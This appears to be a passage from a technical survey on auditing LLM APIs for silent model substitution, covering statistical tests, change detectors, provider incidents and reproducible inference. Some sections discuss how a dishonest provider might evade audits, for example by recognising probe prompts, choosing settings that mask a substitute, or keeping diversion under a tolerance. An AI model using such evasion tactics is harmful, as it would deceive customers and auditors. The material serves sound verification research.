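Cai and colleagues saw this loss when they mixed answers from two 70-billion-parameter Llama models with answers from 8-bit copies of the same models. When a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit copy, the test's power fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate, so it did no better than flagging companies at random. For smaller models, power stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the 8-bit copy. That is much worse than the median reported by Gao and colleagues, and the reason isn't clear, since the two teams used similar prompts and the same answer length.

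The other text-based methods in their comparison did no better against quantization. They trained classifiers on 10,000 answers per model version to tell four models from their 8-bit copies, but accuracy was only 48.7% to 51.7%, where guessing gives 50%. In earlier work by other researchers, the same kind of classifier had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy. Asking a model what it was revealed at best its family and developer, and a system prompt saying it was Llama often changed even that answer. Benchmark scores barely differed, with Llama 3 70B scoring 78.17% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its 8-bit copy scoring 77.84%.

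Token probabilities are more informative, and some APIs return them for a few of the most likely tokens. Cai and colleagues consider using them the best software method available, but found that the probabilities shifted with the type of chip and the serving software even in a controlled setting. A provider can also stop returning them. Cai and colleagues are more hopeful about trusted hardware, which needs the provider's cooperation.

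### Ranking one answer among a hundred

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that makes more use of the weights. The verifier sends each prompt to the company once and to the local copy 100 times, then uses the local copy to score all 101 answers. For each token in an answer, the verifier finds the token's place in the model's list of candidates, ordered from most to least probable, and takes the logarithm of that place, so first place gives 0 and tenth place about 2.3. The average over the answer is its *log-rank* score, which is high if the answer contains many tokens that were unlikely under the declared model.

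The verifier then finds what share r of the 100 local answers score lower than the company's answer, breaking ties at random. If the company serves the same model with the same settings, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Over 100 prompts, about ten values should fall in each tenth of that range. To measure the departure from this even spread, the verifier sorts the n values from smallest to largest and calculates the *Cramér–von Mises* statistic,

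ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r(i)]²,

where r(i) is the i-th smallest value and the sum runs over all n of them. A large ω² means that the company's answers rank too high, too low or too close to the middle.

The verifier sends each prompt only once, so it can use ordinary user questions. This audit is harder for a company to recognise than one that repeats a prompt ten times.

Zhu and colleagues score each test by its average power over substitution rates from 0 to 1. A test that flagged 5% of endpoints at random would score 0.05. Against 4-bit copies, the rank test scored 0.39 for Gemma 2 9B, 0.64 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.59 for Mistral 7B, while the MMD test scored 0.21, 0.63 and 0.50. Against 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral, the rank test scored 0.05, no better than random flagging, and the MMD test was hardly better. Both tests easily detected hidden system prompts written to jailbreak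 the model, with the rank test scoring between 0.86 and 0.90.

On live services, the rank test flagged Llama 3.2 3B in 96% of audits at the provider Nebius and 99% at Novita. At Hugging Face, the MMD test flagged Mistral 7B in every audit, while the rank test flagged it in 19%. Zhu and colleagues traced the difference to Hugging Face's service dropping the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position and broke the MMD test's position-by-position comparison. After they restored the space, the MMD test flagged the model in 21% of audits.

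Zhu and colleagues also ran their rank test on endpoints with a different temperature or top-p cutoff. The test often flagged these endpoints, which the researchers consider desirable because customers who choose a temperature should get it. That is reasonable if the company promises to honour the setting. But a customer who knows only that an endpoint failed the test can't tell whether the temperature or the model changed.

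### Which differences a test must tolerate

The serving software adds differences that no customer chose. Pape and colleagues found that switching serving programs changed many more individual answers than one would expect from the scores. Under Ollama, for example, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 16.6 points lower on school mathematics but gave different answers to 27.37% of the questions. When Llama 3.1 8B answered graduate-level science questions under Ollama, its answers could diverge from the reference as early as the twelfth token. Large differences between programs remained at temperature 0.7, so greedy decoding wasn't the cause.

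Rounding errors cause a verifier less trouble than hidden defaults. When rounding makes two answers diverge, the declared model could easily have written either. Up to the point where answers diverged, most programs gave the chosen tokens log-probabilities within about 0.01 of the reference, a difference of about 1% in probability. Rounding therefore ruins exact matching but should hardly affect a test that scores whole answers under the declared model. Consistent with this, when Zhu and colleagues moved a model to another type of chip, the rank test flagged it in 6% to 9% of audits, close to the intended 5%. A hidden default such as Ollama's repetition penalty, by contrast, changes how often the model produces each answer.

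Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, found the same problem with a much cheaper test. They ask a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, collect 250 answers across five such prompts, and compare the frequencies with those from a trusted endpoint. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents on the four models they priced, and the test detected most whole-model substitutions among 16 models. However, an endpoint could also fail when only its settings had changed, and for some models a minor change was enough. IRIS's random strings also distinguished companies serving the same open model.

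All of these tests compare the company's service with one reference configuration. Gao and colleagues' audit of live services allowed two precisions but fixed the temperature and everything else. To test a wider composite null hypothesis, the verifier needs a threshold that every legitimate configuration would pass.

### What a wider set of honest configurations costs

A test that counts atypical answers shows how much harder this can make detection. Suppose the verifier collects 200 answers and has a rule for calling an answer atypical. In the usual configuration, 1% of the declared model's answers and 50% of the substitute's are atypical. An honest company would then produce two atypical answers on average. By the binomial distribution, it would produce five or more 5.2% of the time and six or more 1.6% of the time. To keep false alarms below 5%, the verifier therefore flags a company that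 produces six or more.

If a dishonest company replaces a tenth of the answers, the share of atypical answers rises to

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.059.

That is 11.8 atypical answers in 200 on average, and the chance of six or more is 0.98. The test is excellent.

Now suppose that some companies legitimately use a setting, perhaps a repetition penalty, under which 5% of the declared model's answers are atypical. Such a company would produce ten atypical answers out of 200 on average, so to keep its false-alarm rate below 5%, the verifier must require at least 16 before raising an alarm. The dishonest company still uses the usual configuration and produces 11.8 on average, so its chance of reaching 16 is only 0.13. The test lost most of its power because the verifier had to accommodate other companies' settings. With the same 200 answers, the power would exceed 0.9 only if the dishonest company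 replaced about a fifth of its traffic instead of a tenth.

The verifier can do better by choosing a measure of oddness that legitimate settings hardly affect.

### Fitting the temperature before counting

*API-TAIL*, the October 2026 preprint by Mei and colleagues at TokenRhythm Technologies, proposes such a measure. A higher temperature or a penalty makes all the answers in a batch somewhat more surprising under the declared model, whereas partial substitution leaves most answers unaffected and adds a few very surprising ones. So the verifier removes any shift shared by the whole batch, then counts the answers that still stand out.

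The calculation starts from *surprisal*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the declared model gave to a token. The verifier runs the returned answer through its local copy and, at each position t, calculates three numbers for a given temperature T: the surprisal s of the token that actually appears, the average surprisal H that the model's own choices would have at that position, and the variance σ² of that surprisal. The score of the whole answer is

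z(T) = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²),

with both sums running over all the tokens. It gives the answer's excess surprisal in units of its standard deviation. If the declared model wrote the answer at temperature T, z should be near 0 and rarely above 3.

For example, suppose the model gives one token a 90% probability and another 10% at every position in a 30-token answer. A genuine answer contains three of the less likely tokens on average, so an answer with exactly three has z = 0. An answer with nine has z of about 3.7.

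The verifier doesn't know the company's temperature, so it tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one at which the batch's z scores add up to nearly zero. If the company runs the model hotter than usual, the fitted temperature rises too and the scores return to normal. A few answers from a substitute can't change the fitted temperature much. When the researchers replaced a tenth of a batch of short answers, the average fitted temperature moved from 0.498 to 0.567. The verifier then counts the answers whose z scores at the fitted temperature are above 3.

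Temperature can't account for every odd answer, because penalties and system prompts also cause some. The verifier therefore runs the declared model locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. These vary the temperature, the cutoffs and the precision of the weights, and include several penalties and a default system prompt. For each configuration, the verifier simulates 2,000 honest audits and finds the number of odd answers that only 5% of them exceed. It uses the highest of these numbers as the threshold for everyone. This keeps the false-alarm rate for every listed configuration at or below 5%, apart from simulation error. For audits of 200 answers, the thresholds were between 5 and 8.

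### Results on real endpoints

The researchers tested two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, that many companies serve through OpenRouter. They counted 26 endpoints as plain honest ones because they advertised 16-bit or 8-bit weights or stated no precision, had no documented system prompt from the company, and responded to changes in temperature. The researchers separately analysed ten others that served 4-bit weights, added a system prompt or ignored the temperature setting. They sent each endpoint two kinds of request, one for answers of at most 30 tokens at temperature 0.5 and one for answers of up to 400 tokens with the company's default sampling settings.

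With 200 requests per audit, the highest false-alarm rate among the 26 endpoints was 6.9%. This is below the 10% limit that the researchers had set in advance, but slightly above 5%, so at least one real endpoint behaved in a way that the list of configurations didn't fully cover.

To measure power, they mixed real answers from substitute models with answers that they generated from the declared model in its default configuration. These are the shares of audits that raised an alarm, again with 200 requests:

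| Declared model | Substitute | Short answers, ρ = 0.05 / 0.10 / 0.25 | Long answers, ρ = 0.05 / 0.10 / 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 0.09 / 0.33 / 0.73 | 0.19 / 0.69 / 0.98 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's platform | 0.11 / 0.42 / 0.78 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.07 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.23 / 0.73 / 0.98 | 0.74 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
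| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.29 / 0.83 / 1.00 | 0.69 / 0.99 / 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.76 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.94 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.29 / 0.89 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.56 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.54 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 1.00 / 1.00 |

At ρ = 0.10, power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 settings, which is high for a test that has to tolerate so many configurations. Each audit cost less than 16 US cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. Unrelated models were the easiest to detect, and the previous release of the declared model was the hardest. Doubling the number of requests raised power in most of the difficult cases. For Qwen3.6-27B from the other provider, power at ρ = 0.10 rose from 0.33 to 0.62 on short answers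 and from 0.69 to 0.93 on long ones.

The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. With the temperature fixed at 1, power at ρ = 0.10 fell to zero for the main substitute in three of the four combinations of model and answer length. The way the temperature was fitted also mattered. Maximum likelihood, the usual method, gives more weight to answers whose surprisal varies more, whereas API-TAIL weights all answers equally. The two methods gave nearly the same temperatures, but maximum likelihood left more odd answers under penalties and system prompts, which raised the threshold for long Qwen answers from 5 to 10. As in the binomial example, the higher threshold reduced power, in this case from 0.69 to about 0.06.

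The verifier needs the full weights. When it calculated the scores from only the 20 most probable tokens, as many as the less restrictive APIs return, power on long Qwen answers fell from 0.69 to 0.08. The verifier also needs penalties on the list of legitimate configurations. Without them, the Qwen developer's own endpoint failed 27% of audits with short answers.

For comparison, the TokenRhythm researchers ran the rank test and model equality testing on short answers against the same list of configurations. Both had zero power at ρ = 0.10, but this is limited evidence against them. The researchers adapted both tests themselves, and in the main comparison they gave model equality testing two answers per prompt instead of the usual ten. A separate check with ten answers per prompt, which used only Qwen, also found zero power at rates up to 0.25. More importantly, neither test can adjust for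 a change of temperature, so a threshold that tolerates many temperatures was bound to weaken them badly. The comparison is fair for a verifier who doesn't know the settings, but the rank test may still be a good choice when the settings are known. Since all the evidence for API-TAIL comes from one company's preprint, it would be good for an independent team to repeat the whole comparison.

### Where the method fails

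The second line of the table is the oddest. Qwen3.6-27B from the developer's own platform was almost undetectable in long answers, with power of at most 0.07 at any value of ρ and with up to 400 requests. The same release from another provider gave power of 0.69 at ρ = 0.10. Presumably the two services used different default settings, and the developer's settings produced text that looked ordinary under the newer model. If so, a dishonest company could look for settings that hide its substitute. The researchers didn't test this strategy.

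Honest companies can also fail an audit. One of the ten special endpoints documents that it adds its own system prompt, and API-TAIL flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. The list of legitimate configurations includes a default system prompt, but evidently one prompt can't represent every other prompt a company might write.

API-TAIL mostly did not flag endpoints with 4-bit weights in the FP4 format. On short answers, it flagged each of them in at most 1.3% of audits. On long answers, it never flagged the Qwen endpoints, but it flagged the Gemma endpoints in 2% to 53% of audits. Most of those Gemma endpoints also ignored the temperature setting, and one added a system prompt, so the higher rates can't be attributed to quantization alone.

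### Whether a quantized copy is still the declared model

Letting 4-bit endpoints pass is a failure only if they should be caught, and researchers disagree about whether they should. Gao and colleagues, Cai and colleagues, and Zhu and colleagues count even an 8-bit copy as a substitute. *API-TAIL* accepts 8-bit endpoints and sets FP4 ones aside, but its legitimate configurations include copies with weights in INT4, another 4-bit format. These two decisions are in tension because a threshold that lets INT4 copies pass can easily let FP4 copies pass too.

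The choice greatly affects which endpoints count as honest. Of the 26 plain honest endpoints, 14 advertised 8-bit weights, eight stated no precision and four advertised 16 bits. Under Gao and colleagues' definition, more than half of the 26 would be in violation.

There is a decent case for accepting 8-bit copies. Many companies advertise them openly, and large models seem to lose little performance. In Cai and colleagues' tests, the 8-bit Llama 3 70B even scored higher than the original on graduate-level science questions. Small models can lose more, though. The 8-bit Llama 3 8B scored 15.24% on a set of difficult mathematics problems, down from 20.43% for the original. Another reason to accept 8-bit copies is that a ban might be hard to enforce from text alone. Gao and colleagues' test detected them well in simulations, but Zhu and colleagues found little power to detect them, as did Cai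 and colleagues for smaller models. The case for accepting 4-bit copies is weaker, because the rank test can often detect them when the other settings are known.

It seems most sensible to hold each company to its own statement. A company that serves 8-bit weights would be dishonest if it advertised 16-bit weights, but not if it advertised 8-bit ones. The verifier could then draw up a separate list of configurations for each endpoint. Shorter lists would allow lower thresholds, and lowering the threshold in the binomial example raised the power from 0.13 to 0.98. This doesn't settle what to do about the eight endpoints that state no precision, but a marketplace such as OpenRouter could require companies to state it, along with their default penalties and system prompts.

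## Closed models changed by their own developers

A customer who doubts the developer of a closed model has no trusted endpoint for reference, and can only compare the model's current answers with its earlier ones. The developer usually declares only a version name. A dated name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, implies that the model served under that name will not change.

### Requests sent to the wrong servers

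An accident at Anthropic shows what partial replacement looks like from outside. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. One of them, a routing error, began on August 5 and sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for an upcoming *context window* (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of one million tokens. At first, it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4 and finished rolling it out on its own platform by September 16.

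The postmortem doesn't explain why these servers gave worse answers to short requests. They may well have been running the declared model in an unsuitable configuration.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The share of users affected can be much higher than the share of messages because each message is another chance to be misrouted. If 0.8% of messages were misrouted at random, someone who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. In fact the routing was "sticky", meaning follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Some users therefore got a run of bad answers while others saw nothing unusual, and their reports seemed to contradict each other.

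The other two bugs date from late August. One occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an answer to an English question could contain a Thai word. The other could drop the most probable token, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not detect the damage. The company says that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, which suggests that its earlier tests also went to correctly configured servers and so couldn't reveal that other requests were going to the wrong ones.

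Users noticed the problem before Anthropic did. They began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback and didn't investigate until they became more frequent and persistent late in the month. Its first public notice about the Sonnet 4 problem, quoted in *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025), gave the share of affected requests only as "a small percentage". Anthropic did not publish the figures of 16% and 30% until its postmortem on September 17.

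The postmortem also states that Anthropic never reduces quality because of demand or server load. There's no evidence that this is false, but customers can't check it. A company that deliberately sent 16% of its requests to a cheaper configuration at busy times could have caused very similar complaints.

Customers could have partly checked for this by sending the same prompts to Anthropic and to Google's cloud platform, and they might have seen a difference. The misrouted share stayed below 0.0004% on Google's platform, while it peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's. Neither platform is an independent reference, because Anthropic serves Claude through both, but an accident may affect some platforms more than others.

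### One token an hour

Repeating a benchmark is the obvious way to watch for changes, but it is expensive. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) used thousands of queries to compare versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks, and those versions were openly identified as different. A later project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

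Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduce the cost by asking for almost nothing. They send the single letter "x" and request one token in reply, together with the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These values fluctuate from one request to the next even when nothing has changed, so the verifier collects several lists from each period and averages them. If a token is missing from a list, the verifier gives it the lowest value in that list. The statistic is

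S = (1/n) Σ |a(i) − b(i)|,

where a(i) is the average log-probability of token i in the earlier period, b(i) is the average in the later one, and n is the number of tokens. If one token moves from −0.70 to −0.75 and another from −1.20 to −1.10, S is 0.075. As in model equality testing, shuffling the lists between the two periods shows how large S gets by chance.

At GPT-4.1's prices, one such request every hour costs 14 US cents a year, and a full comparison of ten old and ten new replies costs about 0.03 cents. Sampling every hour for model equality testing would cost $146 a year.

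To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models by training them a little further, adding noise to the weights, or deleting some weights. They scored each test by its *AUC*, the probability that it ranks a changed model above an unchanged one, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915 overall, and model equality testing scored 0.670. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary *fine-tuning* (further training on new examples). It was less sensitive to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources because it trains only a small add-on. For one of the models, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step.

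The researchers tracked 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months, comparing each day's replies with those of the day before. They raised an alarm only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes. Three involved closed models, including xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure. None occurred on the 19 endpoints that OpenAI ran itself. Nobody outside the providers knows which alarms were right, so the researchers couldn't calculate a false-alarm rate for live services.

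The method depends on the operator's goodwill. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter returned log-probabilities. Their list of models that do so includes models from OpenAI and xAI, but not Claude. A dishonest operator could also easily recognise a lone "x" arriving every hour and use the old model only for that request. The researchers answer that this would risk detectable inconsistencies elsewhere and a worse scandal if discovered. Those risks may deter a large company, but they aren't a technical safeguard.

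### Prompts on which two tokens tie

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), by much the same team, describes a way to detect changes without log-probabilities. The method, B3IT, looks for *border inputs*, which are prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token.

Suppose that only two tokens matter and that the model's raw score for the first exceeds its score for the second by d. At temperature T, the first token's probability is

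p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)).

With a tie, d is 0 and p is 50%. If a small change to the model raises d to 0.01, p becomes 50.25% at temperature 1, which nobody would notice. At temperature 0.01 it becomes 73%, and at 0.001 it is practically 100%. On an ordinary prompt, where d might be 1 before the change, p would be almost 100% at both low temperatures before and after it, so the change would go undetected. The researchers prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, small changes become undetectable on prompts with one clear winner and ever easier to detect on prompts with a tie.

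Exact ties for the most likely next token should be very rare, but rounding makes them fairly common, and small variations between runs then decide which token the model outputs. To find ties, the verifier sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that return more than one answer. This worked for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. The verifier then samples each kept prompt 50 times and records the answers as the reference.

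Each later check sends each of five border inputs three times. For each input, the verifier calculates the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new shares of each token, and then averages the distances across inputs. If the model used to return two tokens equally often for an input and now returns only one of them, the distance for that input is 0.5.

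Hourly checks with B3IT cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, or about 0.025 cents per check. The 14 cents for log-probability tracking covered one request an hour, not fifteen. On a similar set of altered open models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9, and 0.87 after a single fine-tuning step. Model equality testing cost $67 a year to reach 0.88, even when the researchers adapted it to temperature 0.

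In a live trial, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days. They took three samples per prompt, which gives a noisy estimate, and an unchanged endpoint with evenly tied tokens would show an average distance of about 0.25 by chance. They therefore reported a change only if the distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. Eight endpoints met this criterion. For one, Together AI's public changelog confirms that the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. The trial covered inexpensive endpoints, so it provides little evidence about the most expensive closed models.

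### Betting on a change in behaviour

A regulator who has certified a model as safe may not care about one step of fine-tuning. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for whether a particular behaviour has changed. The verifier sends the same prompts to the old and new models, and software scores each answer between 0 and 1 for, say, toxicity.

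The test works like a series of bets that the model has changed. The verifier starts with a stake W of 1. After each prompt, it updates the stake to

W × (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε,

where b is the score of the old model's answer and b′ the score of the new one's. The function φ is a small neural network that learns from the earlier prompts how the two sets of scores differ. The number ε is a tolerance, which sets how much change the verifier is willing to accept. If the behaviour has changed by no more than ε, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The verifier can therefore check after every prompt and stop as soon as the stake reaches 20. If the stake grows by 3% per prompt, that takes about 100 prompts.

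Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models by fine-tuning, saving ten altered versions of each. For Llama 3 8B, with no tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, with false alarms below 5%. Detecting larger changes took only hundreds of prompts, and the test usually detected a switch to a better translation model within 100. The researchers give no price, but hundreds of full answers will cost far more than fifteen single tokens.

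The researchers say that the test isn't designed to find isolated changes such as a *backdoor*, which alters the model's behaviour only when a particular trigger appears. The test also requires answers from the old model. Once a developer has replaced a closed model, nobody outside can send it new prompts, so a regulator would have to collect and store enough answers when certifying the model.

### When only some requests change

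In the controlled experiments with all three methods, every request went to an altered model. If an operator sends only a share ρ of requests to the altered model, the average change each method measures shrinks roughly in proportion to ρ.

For log-probability tracking, this makes the alarm very hard to trigger. At ρ = 0.1, S would exceed 1.0 only if the substitute's log-probabilities differed from the original's by about 10 on average, a factor of 22,000 in probability. For the behavioural test, the tolerance permits some substitution. Richter and colleagues set a strict tolerance of 0.0038, the shift produced by changing Llama 3's sampling settings. A version trained to refuse less was 0.076 away from the original. An operator could send 5% of requests to that version and stay within the tolerance, because 0.05 × 0.076 = 0.0038.

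The Anthropic accident would have been hard to catch too. A tracker that sent one request an hour would have had a 16% chance of reaching a wrong server in the worst hour. B3IT, with fifteen requests, would have had a 93% chance. But even if the wrong servers had always returned tokens that the right ones never produced, the average distance would have risen only from 0.25 to about 0.34, well short of 0.5.

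Counting individual odd replies, as IRIS does, should work better than averaging. But at the initial misrouting rate of 0.8%, a verifier would need 373 requests for a 95% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. Sticky routing could raise that number, just as bursts of diverted requests weaken an IRIS audit.

### What an alarm leaves open

When log-probability tracking raised alarms in 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers what had happened. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. In one case at another provider, only the text of the tokens had changed, not their probabilities, probably because of a superficial change to the *tokenizer*, the software that converts between text and tokens. An alarm shows that the outputs changed, but not whether the cause was a change to the model,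 the settings or the chips.

A detected change does not show that the operator hid anything. B3IT flagged Together AI's redirection even though the company had announced it, so a verifier has to read the changelog before accusing anyone. Even an unannounced change may not be the developer's decision. Chauvin and colleagues point to three incidents in 2025 in which Grok ran on X with an altered system prompt, two blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

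Old recordings also don't reliably show which state was the declared one. If someone had started recording Sonnet 4 at the end of August 2025, their reference would have included misrouted answers, and the repair might have set off a later alarm. A composite null hypothesis is harder to handle with closed models than with open ones, because *API-TAIL* requires running the declared model under each legitimate configuration, which the verifier can't do. The old recordings cover only the configurations that the operator was using at the time.

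A substitution that began before the first recording is even harder to detect. If the operator has diverted a tenth of requests all along, the old and new answers come from the same mixture, and no number of samples will separate them. If it later diverts a fifth, only the increase is detectable. A slow increase may also go undetected, depending on what each check is compared with. The live log-probability tracker compared each day with the previous one, so it could miss a share that grew by one percentage point a day. B3IT compares every check with the original recording, so small increases add up.

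A single set of recordings might still reveal a long-standing mixture if the log-probabilities fell into two distinct groups. But Anthropic serves Claude on three types of chip, and differences between them could produce a similar pattern even with only one model. Even if there were clearly two models, the verifier wouldn't know which was the declared one, and fingerprinting could identify it only with samples from an endpoint the verifier trusted.

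### Rerouting that the developer discloses

Developers also replace models openly. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated monitors check requests to GPT-5.3-Codex for suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model less capable at cyberattacks. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic. Request logs show which model answered, but when OpenAI wrote the page, only a test version of its command-line tool notified users as the switch happened. OpenAI planned to add these notifications to other programs within days.

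Anthropic's API is more explicit. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a developer can choose to send requests that a safety classifier declines to another Claude model, for example from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8. The response names the model that wrote it, marks where the handoff occurred and lists every attempt. Later messages in the conversation may go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Responses to those messages have no handoff marker but still name the model. Only a safety refusal triggers the switch, so an overloaded server produces an error instead of an answer from a weaker model.

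When Anthropic first applied safeguards against using Fable 5 to develop competing frontier models, it did not show users when the safeguards were active. In June 2026, after criticism, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguards visible.

The cheap change detectors would probably all miss rerouting of this kind, disclosed or not. A prompt like the letter "x" doesn't look like a cyberattack, so it would go to the advertised model every time. OpenAI's early checks also applied to whole accounts, so a verifier whose account had never been flagged would have seen no rerouting. To look for undisclosed rerouting, a verifier would need prompts on the sensitive topics and a reference recorded before the rerouting began.

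Labels make the problem easier. Inspect, the evaluation software from UK AISI (the British government's AI Security Institute), records which model produced each answer, so an evaluator can score the fallback answers separately. The label is only the operator's declaration, but it is more precise than a version name on a price list. A verifier can collect the answers labelled Fable 5 and test whether they are consistent with earlier ones. It can also mix in answers labelled Opus as a *positive control*, a known violation used to check whether the test detects one.

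## Providers that share seeds or activation records

A provider can give customers better evidence of which model wrote an answer than a label they have to trust. It can share the random seed it used to choose tokens, or a short record of the model's activations, the numbers computed inside the model as it wrote the answer. A verifier then runs the declared model on the same text and compares the results. This requires the model's weights, so it works for open models and for developers checking their own servers, but customers of a closed model can't do it.

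A model doesn't always produce the same numbers from the same input, which complicates the comparison. The sensitivity of the check depends on how much of this variation a provider can remove.

### Why honest runs differ

Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. On a GPU, the chip's circuits fix that order for small blocks of numbers, and the software divides the calculation into blocks and combines their results. How it does this depends on how much data arrives at once, so the batch size affects the result.

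Very little of this variation is random. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran models repeatedly on rented NVIDIA chips. The results were identical to the last bit whenever the type of chip, the software, the quantization format, the number of chips sharing each layer and the batch size stayed the same. Switching to another chip of the same type or changing the content of the other requests in the batch did not affect the results. The only random differences occurred with some integer-quantized models, whose software let parallel processes add to a shared total in whatever order they finished.

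A provider could therefore make its answers exactly reproducible by reporting its configuration. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one whole number per step. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor, so the verifier might not need the same hardware. This is promising, but Cankaya validated a full pass on only one model, a small one with 4 billion parameters. A provider that runs its own unpublished software would also have to disclose that software.

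Another option is *batch-invariant* software, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20% for one version, while the developer DeepSeek claims that its own version loses very little. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a worse case, in which one request out of eleven needed a reproducible answer. That forced the whole batch onto slower software and cut throughput by 56%.

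Differences between chip types are harder to remove. In the developers' own test of *EigenAI* (2026), a system for reproducible inference, 10,000 runs on two machines with H100 chips matched exactly. Results from A100 chips differed slightly, so the developers propose a separate pool of verifiers for each chip type. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results from a model's linear layers on three generations of NVIDIA chips. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) avoids the problem by using whole numbers, whose sums don't depend on the order of addition. Its method gave the same results on two processor families, but the paper doesn't claim to match the speed of optimized floating-point software.

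According to *LLM-42*, providers mostly use reproducible inference for debugging and verification, not for serving customers, so a verifier usually has to tolerate small differences. *MarginGate* (2026) reports that changing only the batch size altered 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens across five models. If each token had a 1% chance of changing, a 300-token answer would be identical only about 5% of the time.

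### Turning each token into a test

The verifier can run the prompt and the provider's answer through the declared model together, rather than generating a new answer. A single pass gives the model's scores for every position, each based on the text the provider returned, so one early difference does not invalidate the rest of the comparison. This also takes less computing time, because a model processes existing text about three to five times as fast as it generates new text.

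Token-DiFR, the first of two methods in *DiFR*, combines this pass with a shared seed. At each position the model gives every token i a raw score, or *logit*, ℓ(i). Many serving programs then draw a random number g(i) for each token from what statisticians call the Gumbel distribution, and pick the token with the highest total

z(i) = ℓ(i) + T × g(i),

where T is the temperature. This procedure selects each token with exactly the probability that the model and temperature imply. The seed determines all the random numbers, so a verifier who knows it can add the same numbers to its own logits and find the token v that should have won. If the provider returned the token t, the score is

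δ = z(v) − z(t),

which is zero when the two tokens agree.

Suppose that T is 1 and that the logits of "know" and "have" are −0.69 and −0.82, which give probabilities of 50% and 44%. The seed gives random numbers of 0.30 for "know" and 1.50 for "have", so the totals are −0.39 and 0.68, and the model should choose "have". A verifier without the seed would see nothing unusual about "know", but one with the seed would give it a score of 1.07, the difference between the totals. In the example from Yuan and colleagues, where rounding made two answers diverge, the gap between these two words' logits changed by only about 0.13. Rounding can reverse a near tie, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 1.07.

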